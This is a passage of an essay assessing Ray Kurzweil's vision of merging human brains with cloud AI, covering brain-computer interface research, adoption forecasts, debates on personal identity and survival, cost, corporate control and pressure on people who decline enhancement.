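The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would gain much from BCIs. He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. Extra data would help little unless the brain could also interpret it faster. This argument is strong against an implant that only delivers data faster, but Kurzweil could answer that his added layers would do some of the interpreting.

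To send ideas from the cloud into a brain, engineers would need to understand the brain's own signals. Bostrom raised the harder problem that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, whereas computers can exchange files because they share formats. The neurons that represent "debt" in one person depend on what that person has learned and lived through, so engineers couldn't copy a concept into a brain as they would copy a file.

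BCI research offers a partial answer by showing that a brain and a machine can learn to work together without a common format. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded from the brain surface of three people and found the same rough map of face, hand and head movements in all of them, although the details differed (*Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*). Decoders can learn those details from each person's recordings. People adapt too. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that one participant in the finger-typing study went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 with practice, while the design of the decoder stayed fixed.

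It is much less clear that this would work for abstract thought. Researchers can train speech and image decoders because they know which sentence the person is attempting or which picture the person is looking at, but nobody can supply the right answer for a half-formed idea. Even combinations of simple movements are difficult. When two of the participants in the study by Brosler and colleagues attempted speech and gestures at once, decoders trained only on separate attempts did worse than decoders trained on the combination, even with at most ten phrases and ten gestures. Kurzweil might hope that superhuman AI will find a way to learn from unlabelled brain activity. That is possible, but the results so far don't show it.

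### What Allen and Greaves got wrong

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that Kurzweil's schedule ignored a "complexity brake". By this they meant that progress slows because the more scientists learn about a system like the brain, the more special cases they find. They thought human-level AI would require software built on a deep understanding of human cognition, which wouldn't arrive by 2045.

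Kurzweil replied within days in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*. He said that software was improving quickly and that the brain had to be simpler than Allen and Greaves believed. The part of the genome that describes the brain is only about 25 million bytes after compression, far too few to specify every connection separately, so he argued that the brain must repeat a modest number of basic designs many times.

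AI progress has made their claim about software outdated. Companies trained large neural networks that write programs and discuss almost any subject, without first working out how people do these things. Kurzweil was right that AI would advance quickly, though he too had expected it to draw heavily on reverse-engineering the brain.

Merging doesn't allow that shortcut, so the complexity brake is still a good argument about brains. An AI company can choose any design that works, but an interface has to work with the brain a person already has. Kurzweil's point about the genome doesn't help much either, because genes set out how a brain begins to grow, while an interface would have to deal with the connections in an adult's brain, which also reflect decades of experience. AI can analyse recordings faster and propose better designs, but researchers still have to find volunteers, operate on them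 and wait years to learn whether the implants last.

### Will BCIs spread like smartphones?

In 2024 Kurzweil forecast that by about 2034, simple BCIs would affect daily life as smartphones do. Neuralink went from one recipient in January 2024 to more than 30 in November 2026, doubling about every seven months. Even at that pace, only about 450,000 people would have its implant by the end of 2034, while billions have smartphones. Growth from such a small start is also a weak guide, because Neuralink's current trials admit only people with severe paralysis or speech impairments. Musk's 2027 deadline for BCIs in people without disabilities already looks too early.

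Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on devices that need no surgery. A headset that works a few simple controls might sell widely by 2034, particularly if it were built into glasses or headphones people already want. That could fulfil the forecast, but the headset would only do what a mouse does. For the forecast to count as progress towards merging, Subsense, Merge Labs or a competitor would have about eight years to turn laboratory research into a safe consumer product that exchanges detailed signals with the brain.

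## Would the merged person still be you, and who could merge?

Even if engineers built a safe, fast link between the neocortex and the cloud, it would save someone from obsolescence only if that person survived the merger and could get the link on acceptable terms. Kurzweil has thought about survival more carefully than most people who recommend merging, and he admits that he hasn't settled the question.

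### What does Kurzweil think a person is?

Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, describes himself as a pattern that persists while the matter in his body and brain keeps changing. Most cells last only weeks, and he says that even neurons, which last much longer, swap their molecules within weeks. He therefore rejects the obvious answer that he is that matter. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years although the water changes every moment. On this view, called patternism, a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as the pattern continues, whatever carries it.

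The biology is slightly wrong, because neurons keep nearly all their DNA for life. But few people would say they remain the same person because of the atoms in that DNA, so the mistake barely weakens the argument.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil tests whether he would survive merging with a machine by imagining that nanobots replace a small part of his brain with an electronic part that does the same job. He is still there afterwards, just as people with implants for Parkinson's disease are. The nanobots then replace one part after another until his whole brain is artificial. Neither he nor anyone else notices him disappear at any point, so he seems to have survived.

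Next, Kurzweil imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and builds a perfect replica, which has all his memories and could fool his friends. But if someone told him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body, he "may beg to differ". The replica is therefore another person, and destroying the original would kill him even if nobody else could tell.

Kurzweil reasons that if copying him and destroying the original kills him, gradual replacement must kill him too, because both procedures end with an artificial Kurzweil and no biological one. But then the body's ordinary turnover of matter should also kill him repeatedly. He did not resolve this problem in 2002 or 2005, but he remained a patternist.

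Kurzweil wrongly assumes that two procedures with the same result must do the same thing to the person. A choir can replace all its singers over thirty years and still be the same choir. If someone trained a second choir to sound exactly like it and then disbanded the original, the original would be gone. The two cases differ in how the final choir came about. Kurzweil could distinguish gradual replacement from copying in the same way, but he would then have to accept that a person's survival depends on more than the pattern.

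### Which copy is you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar conclusion in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019). She uses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he climbs out of the scanner as ill as before. The android takes over his legal identity, and Sullivan goes to live out his days on the moon.

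The man in the scanner and the android both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man does and the android doesn't. She thinks this rules out surviving any kind of upload. It clearly rules out copying, but gradual replacement could meet her condition because it takes place inside one skull.

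Kurzweil's merger also leaves the brain where it is, but backups would raise the copy problem again. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, in his 2024 book he looks forward to backing up brains digitally. Nautilus adds that a backup might be restored to a newly made body after a fatal accident. By Kurzweil's own reasoning about the replica, the restored person would be someone else.

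The cloud part of a merged mind would also be software from the start, so its operator could run it twice. Because the cloud part would hold nearly all the mind's capacity, the two versions would share almost everything except the brain. While the brain was alive, the version connected to it would have the better claim to be the original. After the brain died, it would be much harder to say which version, if either, was the person. Cloud software often moves between machines, so even Schneider's continuous path would be hard to trace.

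### How much can a person change?

Schneider also worries that if microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave what philosophers call a zombie, a being that acts like a person but experiences nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, she worries that too many changes might end the original person. In *The Future of the Mind*, she asks "At what point will you even be you?" about someone who adds a chip for working memory, then one for the internet, and keeps going.

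Neither worry is a good reason to refuse a modest implant. A device that reads attempted speech doesn't replace any part of the brain, and it leaves its user's memories and character largely unchanged. The worry about zombies also doesn't apply to Kurzweil's cloud layers, as long as the brain keeps working alongside them.

The worry about too much change applies to merged people, and Kurzweil's thought experiment about gradual replacement doesn't answer it. That experiment changes the brain's material but preserves its pattern, while the merger keeps the brain and changes the pattern by adding layers that produce thoughts the brain could never have had. Even if a person could survive being rebuilt in silicon, they might not survive having their mind expanded a millionfold.

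Kurzweil's best reply is that people's patterns change all their lives. A woman of forty has little in common with the four-year-old she used to be, yet nobody thinks the child died. If people added capacity slowly, merging might be like growing up. But on Kurzweil's figures the artificial part would dwarf the brain from the start, and gaining that much capacity at once would be nothing like growing up. A cautious person could add it in stages, but would fall behind those who didn't.

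Kurzweil gives a broader answer in Fortune: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." This may be a reason to call merged people human, but Schneider is asking whether they would be the same individuals who chose to merge.

If a person is their brain, a view Schneider calls brain-based materialism, people would easily survive the merger because they would still have their brains. But the cloud layers would be equipment and their achievements wouldn't be the person's, so Kurzweil's argument that merging prevents obsolescence would fail. Under patternism, the cloud layers can be part of the person, but survival then depends on how far and how fast the pattern changes. Kurzweil needs the AI to become part of someone without changing them so much or so fast that they don't survive. Slow growth might achieve that, though nobody knows how slow it would have to be.

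### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people shouldn't replace their brains even if they think machines can probably be conscious. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, calls the argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right: machines can be conscious | Searle is right: they can't |
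|---|---|---|
| Keep the brain | You live, with moderate enhancements | You live, with moderate enhancements |
| Replace the brain | You live, with far greater enhancements | You die, and an unconscious machine takes your place |

If there is a 20% chance that Searle is right, a figure Agar uses, then replacement has an 80% chance of bringing the greater enhancements and a 20% chance of death. It is the better bet only if 0.8 × the extra benefit is more than 0.2 × the loss from dying, which means the extra benefit must be more than a quarter as large as that loss.

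Agar thinks it would be worth less than that. By the time anyone can replace a brain, medicine may already offer very long, healthy lives, so people would have a lot to lose. Extra intelligence, like extra money, may also matter less the more of it a person has. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. He adds that a vastly enhanced parent might stop caring about their children, which most parents would find chilling.

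Levy (2011), in *Searle's wager*, replies that people can't avoid everything that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions carry some risk. He also thinks that Agar overestimates the danger. The first point is true, but Agar accepts that a tiny risk might be worth taking, so the choice depends on the size of the risk. *Ray Kurzweil* gives a figure of about 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, which works out to just under a 1% chance of dying in a crash over an eighty-year life, a risk most Americans accept. If the chance that Searle is right were also 1%, the benefit of replacement would need to be only about a hundredth as large as the loss from death, and many people might reasonably choose it.

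Nobody knows how to measure that chance. Kurzweil agrees that no scientific test could show whether a machine is conscious, and an upload's own testimony wouldn't help, because an unconscious copy would also claim to be conscious. Given that uncertainty, 20% is not unreasonable, and a healthy person would be wise to wait.

Agar doesn't object to implants in peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision. His wager isn't a reason to refuse cloud layers either, because if Searle is right, someone who adds them gains an unconscious tool and keeps a conscious brain. The danger would come if the layers gradually took over the brain's work. Agar compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. If the assistant were good enough, the patient might never notice the decline.

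### Chalmers's case for going slowly

Chalmers is more hopeful about replacement. In a 2009 talk described in Zimmer's *Can You Live Forever?*, he saw "no difference in principle between neurons and silicon" and recommended uploading "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout".

Chalmers had argued since the 1990s that consciousness would probably survive the replacement of neurons with chips, one by one. If each chip does exactly what the old neuron did, the person goes on reasoning as before and still says that red looks vivid. If consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded slowly, the person would be thinking clearly while being wrong about almost everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds both possibilities harder to believe than that consciousness continues.

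This is a good answer to Agar's comparison with Alzheimer's, because the disease damages a patient's reasoning and the chips wouldn't. But it isn't a proof, because people can be badly mistaken about their own experience. Some people who go blind after brain damage sincerely insist that they can see, although they walk into furniture, which Chalmers's person wouldn't do. The argument is also about chips that match neurons exactly, whereas Kurzweil wants parts that are much better.

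For people who die before they can upload, Chalmers offered what he called "the Buddhist view". On this view, waking each morning is a little like the start of a new person, and if ordinary survival amounts to no more than that, rebuilding someone from records is good enough. Anyone who accepts this can stop worrying about whether a copy would still be them, but they also have less reason to care whether they merge or leave a worthy successor.

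### Would the rich share it?

Torres argues that most people would never get the chance to merge, because technology billionaires "will never permit the masses to join them". Torres points to the billionaires' gated communities, bunkers and hopes of leaving for Mars. The argument is mainly about uploading, but it would also apply to a brain link.

This shows how some billionaires like to live, but it is weak evidence about what they would sell. AI companies want huge numbers of customers, and ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, according to Torres's own essay. A company with a working brain link would have the same reason to sell it widely.

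Kurzweil answers that information technology always gets cheaper. In the 2005 book he says that a product at first works badly and only the rich can afford it, but it improves as its price falls, until it works extremely well and is almost free. He estimated in 2005 that a technology took about ten years to spread from the rich to everyone, and he expected that delay to shrink to two or three years by 2025. In Barcelona he said that prices in information technology fall by 50% a year. At that rate, a $100,000 brain link would cost about $800 after seven years and less than $100 after ten.

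Phones have become much cheaper, but medical devices often stay expensive. Cochlear implants have been on sale for about forty years and still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, including surgery. Kurzweil's medical example is AIDS drugs, whose price fell from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about $100 in poor countries. But the price fell largely because generic manufacturers started competing and campaigners fought over patents. Kurzweil calls it tragic that rich countries didn't share the drugs sooner, when millions were dying. A link that needed no surgery might become cheap more quickly, though regulators would still want proof that it was safe.

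Even a short delay would matter, because keeping a job depends partly on how a person compares with others. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months and poorer people get each improvement three years late, the rich will always have nearly five times as much capacity (2^2.25 is about 4.8). With a ten-year delay, they would have about 180 times as much.

The rich could also buy more computing capacity. A billionaire's phone is much like a teacher's, but companies sell cloud computing by the unit, so someone who spends a thousand times as much can have roughly a thousand times the capacity. Kurzweil has a good argument that most people could eventually afford some kind of merged mind, but the cheap kind wouldn't necessarily keep anyone employable.

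### Who would control the cloud part?

Kurzweil says in the 2005 book that enhancement will be no more of a luxury than search engines. But search engines are free because advertisers pay for them, and users don't decide how the engines rank results. A company that owned the cloud part of someone's mind could change how it worked, raise the price or switch it off. If, as Kurzweil expects, people couldn't tell which thoughts came from the cloud, they might mistake a paid suggestion for their own idea.

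Some patients already depend on a company for an implant. Second Sight, which made a retinal implant that gave blind people some artificial vision, stopped supporting it around 2020, when more than 350 people had one. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that surgeons removed it after its maker ran out of money, although she wanted to keep it. A merged person who lost the cloud part of their mind might lose most of their ability to think.

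Kurzweil asks, "Who is controlling the nanobots?" He warns that governments, extremists or a clever individual could use them to influence or control people's thoughts, and he expects others to invent defences. He doesn't mention the company that sells the nanobots, and the New Republic similarly faults him for showing little suspicion of governments and corporations in his 2024 book.

People would have more control if they could run the artificial layers on computers they owned. But a home computer has far less capacity than a data centre, so they would have to give up some of the power that made merging attractive.

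The law could also help. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology addresses mental privacy, including the need for explicit consent, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. On enhancement, it advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people. But the recommendation doesn't bind governments, and keeping brain data private wouldn't give people control over software that did most of their thinking.

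### What happens to people who refuse?

In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that people who stay biological "really won't notice" the Singularity. Machines would need only a tiny fraction of their capacity to meet all these people's needs, and would seem to be their "transcendent servants". He was more dismissive in the 2005 book, where he wrote that the winner of any debate about enhancement was easy to predict, because enhanced people "will be far better debaters". But good debaters can win with bad arguments, so people who had refused enhancement would have good reason to distrust the result.

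If the 2001 prediction is right, people who refuse to merge could have something like Moravec's comfortable retirement. Agar doubts this would last. The transhumanist James Hughes thinks democracies could protect enhanced and unenhanced people equally, and Agar accepts that this might work while the gap between them is moderate and steady. He sees little chance of a stable agreement once only one side's powers are growing exponentially. Merged people might still treat unenhanced people better than machines with no human past would, at least at first, because they would remember being unenhanced and many would have unenhanced parents and friends.

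Kurzweil expects few people to refuse. When Science Friday asked him about connecting brains to the cloud, he compared people who now insist they would never do it to those who once didn't expect to carry phones. He is probably right that many would change their minds. But a choice can also become a requirement, as it has with phones, which many jobs are now hard to do without. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations".

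If employers still wanted human workers, people might merge mainly to keep their jobs. A mild form of this pressure already exists among students. Zimmer describes healthy students taking Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, to help them concentrate. They can stop when their exams are over, but a worker who disconnected from the cloud might lose their job and the skills their brain no longer practised. Governments could forbid employers to require a brain link, but it would be much harder to stop employers from preferring applicants who already had one.
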